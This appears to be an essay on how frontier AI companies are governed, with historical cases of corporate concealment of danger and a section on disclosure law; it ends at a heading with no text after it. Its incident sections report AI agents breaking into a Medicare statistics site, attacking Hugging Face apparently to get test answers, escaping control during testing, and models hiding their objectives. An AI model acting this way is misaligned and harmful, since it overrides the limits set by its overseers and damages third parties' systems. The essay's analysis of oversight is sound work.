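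A public benefit corporation can also give up that status. Since 2020, Delaware has let companies do this with a simple majority of shareholder votes, unless their charter requires more. Musk founded xAI as a public benefit corporation in Nevada, but CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had dropped the status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for straying from its mission.

### OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shareholders. Training large models soon cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would get everything above that.

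A profit cap can make investors more careful. An investor whose stake has reached the cap gains nothing from another gamble but can still lose everything, so they have no financial reason to take one. An investor far below the cap has about as much reason to gamble as an ordinary shareholder. OpenAI's cap would have done the most good once the company had become extremely valuable, but OpenAI abolished it in 2025.

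On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, for not being "consistently candid" with the directors. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). Many of them had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

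Fortune reports that safety concerns contributed to the dismissal. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that trust had broken down between Altman and the board, and that product safety was not the cause. So this was probably not a clear contest between safety and profit. But it shows that a legal right to dismiss the chief executive is of little use if the employees refuse to accept the dismissal. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board, but it could offer every employee a job.

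In October 2025 OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of them and Microsoft about 27%. The foundation kept the right to appoint and remove all the company's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, set further conditions for allowing the change. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model.

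On paper, this is the strongest protection at any of the three companies. The committee could order a delay even if it cost OpenAI a tenth of its revenue, and the directors would not be allowed to count the lost money against the delay. Two officials who own no shares could take the company to court if it broke the conditions.

In practice, someone has to decide whether a question is about safety, and a company in a hurry could describe a doubtful release as an ordinary product decision. The same people make up most of both boards, so the foundation's directors would largely supervise themselves. The foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI shares, which gives it a financial reason to avoid long delays, even if it would spend the money on good causes. Employees could also threaten to leave again.

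### Anthropic

Several OpenAI employees left in 2020 and founded Anthropic. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL, names the global health leader Neil "Buddy" Shah as the trust's chair. The trust's other members include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit.

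Shareholders elect the other three directors and vote on general matters such as shareholder proposals. In these votes, a single Class F share carries 50.1% of the total, however many other shares Anthropic issues. The share belongs to a company whose members are seven of Anthropic's founders, and a majority of them decides how to use it. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, points out that four people can therefore control these votes. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), if the founders cannot agree, the share's votes generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders.

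Suppose Amodei wanted the six-month delay and investors objected. Ordinary shareholders have 49.9% of the general vote, so they would lose unless some of the founders sided with them. They would have no say over the trust's four directors. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, but their shares have no general vote. As long as the directors supported him, Amodei could go ahead, even if the delay cost a tenth of revenue.

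If Amodei wanted to release the model and the trustees wanted to wait, the trustees could not order a delay themselves. According to Popular AI, the prospectus gives them no authority over strategy or daily management. They would have to persuade the four directors they had elected, or replace them with people who agreed, and those directors could then order the delay or dismiss Amodei. The trustees would first need to know about the danger. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that before the share sale, the company's charter required it to warn the trust in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. That right is much narrower than access to every safety test.

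The trustees might also lose if the dispute went further. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule them. Anthropic designed the trust so that a large majority of shareholders could check the trustees, with the required majority growing as the technology became more powerful. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes this as a safeguard for investors. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, complained that shareholders could apparently overrule or even abolish the trust under unpublished rules. The writer loops found that the September 2026 version of the charter did not allow this without the trust's consent, and concluded that any power to dissolve the trust must be in its own agreement, which was still secret. In October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic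 vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, described the trust as enormously influential but opaque.

The trustees' backgrounds matter too. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks well suited to supervising a company but not to supervising AI safety. Bernanke knows a great deal about financial crises, but he would depend on others to tell him whether a model was safe. The board does have a safety and risk committee. According to KSL, its members in October were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

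Anthropic has now sold shares to the public under these rules. It priced 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November, and trading started the next day (Anthropic, 2026). The expected range had been $70 to $78, according to *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026). Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion, including money from a private sale to seven chip and technology companies.

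Earlier in the year, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* had suggested that the company's public purpose might put off some investors. The high price could mean that investors were willing to pay for that purpose, or that they did not expect it to cost them much. The second seems more likely because, in Mowshowitz's view, the prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. Anthropic also tells investors in the prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up AI research.

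Anthropic's suppliers may influence it more than its voters do. Zinner reports that Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing, and that about $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic can afford to lose a tenth of one year's revenue, but a series of long delays would make these payments harder to meet. Some of its financing also depends on progress. The chipmaker AMD, for instance, will buy another $2.5 billion of Anthropic's shares only as Anthropic receives and installs more AMD chips. Zinner found no evidence that any supplier has used such terms to pressure Anthropic.

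The founders' control will end one day. The Class F share starts to lapse when no more than two founders or their successors remain. Once it has lapsed, shareholders will elect only about a third of the board each year, which will slow any hostile takeover. The trust would then matter more, and the company might have a chief executive who never shared the founders' worries about AI.

### SpaceX

SpaceX is an ordinary Texas company with no special duty to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes Class A shares with one vote each and Class B shares with ten. A person who holds all the Class B shares therefore needs only slightly more than one-eleventh of the company to outvote everyone else. Class B shareholders also elect a majority of the directors by themselves. Musk has enough Class B shares to choose that majority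 and enough votes overall to choose the other directors too.

If safety cost SpaceX a tenth of its revenue, Musk would decide whether to pay. He could accept the loss more easily than most chief executives, since no shareholder could remove him and the company also earns money from rockets and satellites. If he preferred to release the model, directors who objected would soon lose their seats. A lawsuit would probably fail, because courts defer to business decisions. Texas also lets listed companies set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of the shares, that shareholders must own before they can sue on the company's behalf. In a company valued at $1 trillion, a 3% stake is worth $30 billion.

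Because Musk faces so few checks, the safety of SpaceX's AI depends largely on whether he acts on his high estimate of the risk or on his belief that others will build the technology anyway. Anthropic's founders are similarly protected from investors, but four of them have to agree, and the trust's directors could still overrule them.

### Employees as a check

In theory, employees are well placed to stop a dangerous release. They see the test results, and competitors are eager to hire them. In *Should AI companies become profit-maximizing firms?*, Nottingham guesses that fewer than 100 people are skilled enough to lead the research towards superintelligence, and that many of them care about things other than money. If ten of them refused to work on a model, the company would have to listen. A reader replied that the companies need so much capital that they will try to please investors anyway.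 Both could be right, since a company needs both its best researchers and its funding to stay at the frontier.

Owning shares makes employees less willing to use this power. An engineer with $10 million in company shares would lose $1 million if a delay lowered the share price by a tenth. Employees of private companies often have to wait for a special sale to sell their shares, so a crisis just before the sale can cost them a great deal, as the one at OpenAI in 2023 could have. After a public listing, once employees are allowed to sell, those who are worried can take their money and leave, and anyone who stays after selling has less reason to fear a fall in the price. Anthropic gives employees other than its founders special shares that vote on a few limited matters.

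Contracts can keep former employees quiet as well. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former staff from the promise. According to the critical post *What could be more topical on the EAF*, Anthropic had put similar promises into some severance agreements and changed its practice only after OpenAI was criticised.

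Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote publicly that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon did not call the companies' safety work fake. He thought it was too weak for the pressure it faces, because researchers who see the dangers carry on for fear that a competitor would go faster. He also thought that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

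Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, publicly agreed with much of this. (Alignment means making an AI system's aims match what people want.) Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". It is remarkable that a senior employee could write this and keep his job. But his answer included no promise to change how fast Anthropic would go.

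David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) reports that he called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Outsiders cannot easily check either account, because both concern decisions made inside the company.

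### Should worried employees leave?

On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. There is a good case for his advice. Researchers who stay give the company their skills, and their presence may reassure the public and regulators that someone responsible is in charge. Those who leave can speak more freely and work for universities, governments or independent testers, which have far fewer experts than the companies. If a company rejects most of its researchers' arguments for safety, staying a few more years may achieve little.

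The case for staying is that someone who worries about extinction has to take part when the company decides whether to release a model. Some safety research also requires access to the most capable models, which outsiders often don't have. If everyone with that worry left, the company would still have its chips, money and customers, and Hubinger's replacement might put the risk at zero and see no need for a delay. The company would also have fewer employees who might threaten to leave over a dangerous release.

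However, the argument that a replacement would be worse also keeps companies racing. It is strongest for people who change decisions, and weak for someone whose main contribution is to make models more capable. A pretraining researcher like Coxon probably slows the company down a little by leaving, whereas a safety researcher who leaves may mostly slow down the safety work. One resignation rarely stops a release, but a large group that agreed in advance to leave if the company broke a specific promise could give it a strong reason to keep that promise. OpenAI's employees showed in 2023 that such a threat can work within days, though they used it to bring back a chief executive.

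### Has any structure changed a costly decision?

The best evidence would be a case where executives wanted to release a profitable product, a trust, foundation or public purpose stopped them, and the company lost a lot of money as a result. There is no publicly known case like this at a frontier AI company.

Anthropic has made some costly choices. It restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model that was particularly good at finding ways into computer systems, and it has never built image or video generators, which could have earned money. According to the prospectus, it gave up the generators to save computing power for research and safety, though a company might also do this to concentrate on its most profitable customers. The executives seem to have made both decisions, and nobody had to force them. Their control may have made this easier, because they did not have to fear being voted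 out.

There is also some evidence against the structures. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if competitors didn't, and neither the board nor the trust prevented it. They may have agreed that the promise was unwise, so this doesn't prove they were powerless. But it suggests that a body with a public mission can accept the same argument about competitors that a profit-seeking board would.

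Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, provides a clearer test outside AI. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the two companies agreed that an independent board would protect its social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli settlements. Several American states then sold Unilever investments from their pension funds, worth almost $1 billion across seven states, according to Fortune. The agreement had let Ben & Jerry's make a decision that Unilever disliked and that cost Unilever money. But Unilever still owned the assets, and in 2022 it sold the Israeli business to a local company, which went on selling the ice cream in the settlements.

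In Denmark, foundations have controlled large companies, including the insulin maker Novo Nordisk, for much longer. Steen Thomsen and colleagues found in 2018 that Danish companies owned by foundations borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer than others. Foundation ownership may make companies more patient, but careful businesses may also be more likely to end up owned by foundations. A patient company may still endanger other people.

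OpenAI's or Anthropic's safeguards may already have worked in private. In 2025 the chair of OpenAI's safety committee, Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press that the committee could ask the company to delay a release until it had added protections. He declined to say whether the committee had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential.

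## What companies did when they learned their products were dangerous

A company is usually the first to learn that its product is dangerous, because it runs the tests, employs the first people to fall ill and receives the complaints. When proceedings are confidential, outsiders depend on what the company chooses to tell them.

Suppose a company earns $100 million a year from a product, and its scientists find that the product causes cancer. Publishing the result would cut that annual profit by $80 million. If the company instead spends $5 million a year on research and advertising that dispute the danger, it gains $75 million for each year of delay. The victims might win $500 million in court twenty years later, but at a discount rate of 10%, that would cost the company about $74 million in today's money, slightly less than it gains from one year of delay.

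A company can easily create doubt about the dangers of its product because it only has to persuade people that the question is still open, not prove that the product is safe. Early evidence of harm is often weak enough for executives to believe this themselves, but some knew it was false. An executive of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo, "Doubt is our product".

### Leaded petrol

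In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped petrol from "knocking", or exploding unevenly in the engine. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. Alcohol also prevented knocking, but each gallon of petrol needed much more of it, and General Motors could not control its sale through patents. In 1924 the company and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to sell the lead additive. That October, five workers at a Standard Oil refinery died after hallucinations and convulsions, and dozens more fell ill. Several cities and states banned leaded petrol, and Ethyl suspended sales.

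The US Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, held a conference on leaded petrol in Washington on 20 May 1925. Ethyl's Frank Howard described the lead additive as an "apparent gift of God". Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, feared that poisoning would develop so slowly that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. The conference lasted one day and left the question to a committee of experts, who examined 252 men in Ohio. In January 1926 they reported "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided companies handled it carefully. They added that longer exposure might reveal harm and asked for further studies at public expense.

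Congress never funded those studies, and for about forty years most American research on the subject came from Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, whose laboratory at the University of Cincinnati depended on money from Ethyl, General Motors and the chemical company DuPont. Kehoe held that the body naturally contains lead and gets rid of small amounts safely, and that nobody should restrict the additive until someone had proved harm at ordinary levels. To find out how much lead was natural, he tested Mexican villagers who lived far from traffic, but they ate from lead-glazed dishes, which were another source of lead.

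Kehoe's position began to collapse in 1965, when the geochemist Clair Patterson calculated that Americans carried about a hundred times as much lead as their distant ancestors. Federal regulators ordered the first reductions in petrol's lead content in 1973. By then General Motors, one of the additive's creators, had sold its share of Ethyl and needed unleaded petrol, because lead ruins the catalytic converters that carmakers were preparing to fit. The United States completed its ban for road vehicles in 1996, 71 years after the conference, and Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars in 2021.

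Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that lead from petrol had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, an average of 2.6 each. This is an enormous harm, but it never came close to threatening humanity's survival. The population kept growing, and the average American's blood lead level fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990, once refineries began removing lead from petrol.

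### Exxon's climate projections

Exxon's scientists began briefing its managers on global warming in 1977. In a study published in *Science* in January 2023, Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared the projections that Exxon and ExxonMobil scientists had reported up to 2003, in internal documents and journals, with the temperatures that followed. Depending on the method, between 63% and 83% of the projections were consistent with what happened. The average projected warming was 0.20°C per decade.

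The study also gave each projection a skill score. A perfect projection scores 100%, and one that does no better than assuming no warming scores zero. For example, if a projection is 0.20°C per decade and actual warming is 0.18°C, the error is 0.02°C, or 11% of the actual warming, so the score is 89%. Exxon's projections averaged 72%. Those that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

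Exxon said something very different in public. In 1997 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an oil industry congress in Beijing that the Earth was cooler than twenty years earlier. In 2000 ExxonMobil ran a newspaper advertisement titled "Unsettled Science". The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, calculated that the company gave nearly $16 million between 1998 and 2005 to organisations that disputed climate science. That total equals about four hours of ExxonMobil's profit in 2005, which was $36 billion for the year.

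ExxonMobil responded to the 2023 study by saying that people who talk about what "Exxon Knew" are "wrong in their conclusions". It cited a 2019 ruling in which a New York judge praised its employees' diligence and rejected the state's claim that the company had misled investors about the costs of climate regulation. But that case concerned investors, and the judge wrote that he was not absolving the company of responsibility for contributing to climate change.

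A stronger defence is that Exxon did not keep the science secret. Its researchers published much of their work in academic journals, and government and university scientists were reaching similar conclusions. Nor could anyone in 1985 know which projections would turn out to be accurate. But executives knew what their own experts considered most likely, and they told the public something else. A company can delay action even when the science is public by making it look less certain than it is.

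Climate change comes closer than lead to being a species-level risk, because it affects the whole planet for centuries and its worst outcomes are poorly understood. Most researchers, however, do not expect it to cause extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* (2020), based on his personal judgment, that it has about a one in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century.

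### CFCs and the ozone layer

Midgley also led the team that developed chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in 1928. CFCs were neither toxic nor flammable, which made refrigerators much safer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, destroying the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light.

DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, called the claim that they damage the ozone layer an unproven hypothesis. In 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if "reputable evidence" showed a danger to health, but DuPont would decide which evidence was reputable. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but producers fought wider limits. DuPont looked for substitutes but largely gave up around 1980, because they would cost several times as much as CFCs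 and customers didn't have to switch.

British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The next year DuPont accepted the case for international limits, and in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Three US senators then reminded DuPont of its promise. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused, writing that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts. On 15 March a NASA panel reported that ozone had also fallen over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

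Given those dates, new evidence clearly mattered, but the treaty had already lowered what the decision would cost DuPont. Once every producer faced the same limits, customers would have to buy substitutes, which DuPont was in a good position to sell. Later amendments brought the end of CFC production in rich countries forward to 1996. DuPont also made tetraethyl lead, which had killed some of its own workers in the 1920s, so a difference in corporate character does not easily explain why the two cases ended so differently.

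| Product | Share of the producer's business | Could the producer sell the replacement? | First major rule to bind competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Almost all of Ethyl's at first | Not at a similar profit | US limits in 1973 |
| Fossil fuels | Almost all of Exxon's | Only in part | No worldwide limit on production |
| CFCs | About 2% of DuPont's sales | Yes | Montreal Protocol in 1987 |

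Profit and survival are most likely to align when a company can sell a safer product and an industry-wide rule stops competitors from undercutting it with the dangerous one. Even under those conditions, DuPont acted only after scientists had measured the damage to the ozone layer. That was early enough for it to begin slowly recovering, but a company that waited for measured damage from a threat to human survival might act too late.

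Of the three, CFCs came closest to threatening everyone. In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues modelled what would have happened if CFC production had kept growing by 3% a year. In their model, the world lost two-thirds of its ozone by 2065, and fair skin burned in about five minutes of summer sun at the latitude of Washington. In 2021, Paul Young and colleagues estimated that the damage to plants and the warming from the CFCs themselves would have made the planet about 2.5°C hotter by the end of the century. People might have survived these changes, but harvests would have suffered badly.

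Luck also limited the damage to the ozone layer. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that the industry could have chosen compounds based on bromine instead of CFCs. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than the chlorine in CFCs, so he thought a catastrophic ozone hole would have opened everywhere during the 1970s, before anyone knew how to explain it.

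### Warning investors about extinction

Unlike Ethyl and Exxon, frontier AI companies warn people about their own product, though some critics call the warnings marketing. The risk factors in Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) gives the filing's most widely quoted sentence in full. In it, Anthropic writes that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI, without appropriate safeguards, oversight and security, could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The sentence gives no probability, although Amodei has given one in public.

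Anthropic is more direct about its existing models and safeguards, telling investors that its most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone develop chemical or biological weapons, and that its safeguards "are incomplete" and have been circumvented before. Nolan adds that the models have become better at concealing their objectives, so the company's ability to measure how well their aims match people's "may decline". The models also do a growing share of Anthropic's safety research, which a badly behaved model could undermine. Mills quotes an admission that abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

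No tobacco company in the 1950s sold shares with warnings like those in Anthropic's IPO prospectus. But a prospectus exists to help people decide whether to buy shares. Chakravorti (2026), the Fletcher School's dean of global business, objects in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the prospectus counts harm to others only where that harm could become a cost to Anthropic. One listed risk is that the company's own statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation".

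Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a "Public Risk Statement" alongside its prospectus, describing the risks to the public. He compared the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks that he had compiled with Oxfam, and found that the prospectus mentions people's overreliance on AI once and never mentions their loss of skills. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must already report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects, but he thinks these reports describe effort more than results.

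His examples, such as a doctor whose skills decline, describe harms far smaller than extinction. A public statement about a risk to human survival would need to include the company's own estimate of the probability, the test results behind that estimate and the conditions under which the company would stop. Someone would also have to check the statement. The cover of the prospectus carries a standard notice from Anthropic that no regulator has judged the document's accuracy or adequacy.

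The warning did not put investors off. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) reports that the company's shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. Investors may have thought the danger remote, but even those who took it seriously had no financial reason to pay less. Suppose $100 of shares will be worth $120 next year if humanity survives, and $100 of government bonds will be worth $105. A 5% chance of extinction reduces the expected value of both by 5%, so the shares remain the better choice. Disclosure can make investors pay less for a company's shares because of the risk of lawsuits or a government ban, but not because of the risk that all investments become worthless together.

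### What happened at Medicare

A general warning harms a company less than a report that its system broke into a particular computer on a particular day. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that provides statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government later released to reconstruct what happened next.

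OpenAI had asked an AI agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a health institute, then turned to the Medicare site and extracted both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed a public tip address at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site. The email described a "security vulnerability" that a model had found and used. OpenAI wrote that it had seen no evidence that the model reached patients' records.

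For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. Such a failure of monitoring may be more worrying than concealment when human survival is at stake, because a company cannot disclose or stop what it hasn't noticed. The remaining 29 days look more like the older cases, since OpenAI knew what had happened while the Australians did not. The government was also slow. Services Australia took a day and a half to see OpenAI's email, and the prime minister's office heard about it only nine days after OpenAI sent it.

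Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who made the breach public at the United Nations in late September, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response. The damage seems to have been small.

### Internal models have fewer safeguards

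The agent ran on a model that OpenAI used only internally. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that this model lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Testers have good reason to remove a model's refusals, because they learn little about how well it can hack if it refuses to help. But then only containment and monitoring are left to prevent harm.

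California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of knowingly testing dangerous models in a flawed environment and missing signs that its agents had escaped. The case centres on the July attack on Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), and Hugging Face believes they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

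OpenAI told California's investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The state's Attorney General also accuses it of answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. No court has yet tested these allegations. The undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell without the details. OpenAI says it is building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring.

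Other companies have had similar accidents. Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials and read someone's personal information. Anthropic disclosed this in its prospectus and said it had found no sign that the models pursued aims of their own or tried to evade oversight.

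Most public knowledge about AI safety comes from customers, academics and journalists studying the products they can buy, so it is a weaker guide to the models companies are still developing. The state's complaint describes the models OpenAI is developing as drastically more advanced than those on the market. A model that could escape human control might do so before its release, when only the company's own staff and software are monitoring it.

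### What the law makes companies disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is the main American law on the subject. The largest developers must publish a safety plan, as well as a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also send the state regular summaries of any catastrophic risks they have found from using models internally, though the public does not see these. A company must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

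The definition of such an incident is narrow. A company that loses control of a model generally has to report it only if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold. The Medicare breach would probably not have met it either. If it had, and the same deadline had applied, OpenAI's 29 days would have been about twice the limit.

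Injuries are the wrong threshold for reporting extinction risks, because the most useful reports concern failures that have not yet hurt anyone. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses for the same reason. A very low threshold would produce more minor reports than officials could handle, but they could handle the more than 80 incidents that OpenAI counted.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving the government power to check their claims. So far, California has relied more on trust than on checking. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses,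 2026) notes that newer state laws create a voluntary scheme for approved auditors and, from 2029, a register of AI auditors, but do not require any company to be audited. In September the governor asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory verification and wider incident reporting.

In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The EU's whistleblower rules have explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

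Employees can reveal what a company leaves out, but they may fear retaliation. California's SB 53 bars large AI developers from punishing or silencing staff who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, and requires them to provide an anonymous reporting channel. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments narrowed the group the law protects. It now covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors are not covered, and an engineer who trains models and happens to see an alarming result may not be either. Other California laws protect any employee who reports a crime or a regulatory violation, but building a very dangerous AI model may involve neither.

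Anthropic's share sale gave its employees another protection, because federal law forbids listed companies from punishing staff who report fraud against shareholders. The law would protect an employee who believed the company had lied to investors about a dangerous model, but not one who believed it had told investors the truth and was endangering everyone anyway.

### Are the old cases a fair guide?

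The cases of lead, Exxon and tobacco are famous because they went badly and because lawsuits and journalists exposed internal documents. A company that found a danger early and quietly withdrew the product left no scandal for historians to study. American carmakers recall millions of vehicles in a typical year, often without a government order, though the law requires them to report defects within days.

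Sometimes the company that denies a danger is right. In the 1990s thousands of women sued Dow Corning, claiming that its silicone breast implants had caused diseases of the immune system, and the company filed for bankruptcy in 1995. Four years later a major review by the US Institute of Medicine found no convincing evidence that implants caused such diseases. People who argue that companies hide the truth rarely cite this case. Still, false alarms may be less common than businesses suggest. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms for the European Environment Agency in 2013 and judged only four to be genuine. But officials usually act only on fairly strong evidence, so this finding is a poor guide to how often weaker warnings turn out to be wrong.

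The three cases therefore show that companies can hide the dangers of their products, but we can't use them to estimate how often companies do so. That frequency matters a great deal for most products, but when a product threatens the survival of the species, one concealed danger could be enough to cause extinction. If AI companies promptly disclosed 95% of their dangerous discoveries, the chance that they had hidden at least one would exceed 50% after 14 discoveries.

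AI companies may be more open about the dangers of their products than Ethyl or Exxon were. Many of their employees worried about the danger before they joined, and they move easily between companies that would like to hear about each other's failures. The companies also have less reason to hide a danger that their chief executives already discuss in public. But OpenAI and Anthropic resemble Exxon more than DuPont, because AI is almost their whole business. They could sell a safer model, but no common rule yet stops a competitor from selling a more capable and more dangerous one.

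Outsiders could also check the older claims without a company's permission. Patterson measured lead in the oceans and in polar snow, Charles Keeling recorded carbon dioxide on a Hawaiian volcano from 1958, and the British team measured ozone from the ground in Antarctica. Hugging Face could detect the July attack because the agents had entered its systems, but if they had stayed inside OpenAI's network, nobody outside the company would have had anything to measure.

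## How companies shape the rules meant to restrain them

A government could require AI companies to accept inspections, but the companies would probably help write the requirement. They employ many of the people who understand the technology, and they follow AI bills more closely than almost anyone else. Some of this influence is useful, because officials who never spoke to the industry would write unworkable rules. Influence becomes regulatory capture when an industry steers regulation towards its own interest and away from the public's.

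### Why a few companies can outweigh everyone else

Suppose a safety rule would cost three companies $1 billion a year each and be worth $30 a year to each of 340 million Americans. The public would gain about $10 billion a year and the companies would lose $3 billion, so the rule is worth having. Each company would be willing to spend $50 million to defeat it. But a citizen who spent a day studying the bill and writing to Congress would give up more than $30 worth of time.

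The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why larger stakes don't solve this problem. If a rule lowered everyone's risk of death by one in 1,000, it would be worth about $10,000 to each American at the government's usual value of a life. But one more letter would hardly change the chance of the rule passing, and if it passed, people who wrote nothing would get the same protection, so each person has a reason to leave the work to others. Three companies, however, can easily agree to share the cost of a campaign, and each can see whether the others have paid. Many of those with the most to lose from risks to the whole species are foreigners or people not yet born, who have no vote.

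In his 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*, the Chicago economist George Stigler built on Olson's idea (ProMarket, 2021). He argued that industries usually acquire regulation and design it mainly for their own benefit. In the early 1930s, for example, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a load of 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, but let trucks that served only one station carry 14,000 pounds. Stigler predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to keep out new competitors. It would prefer this to a cash subsidy, which newcomers would want to share.

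### When influence counts as capture

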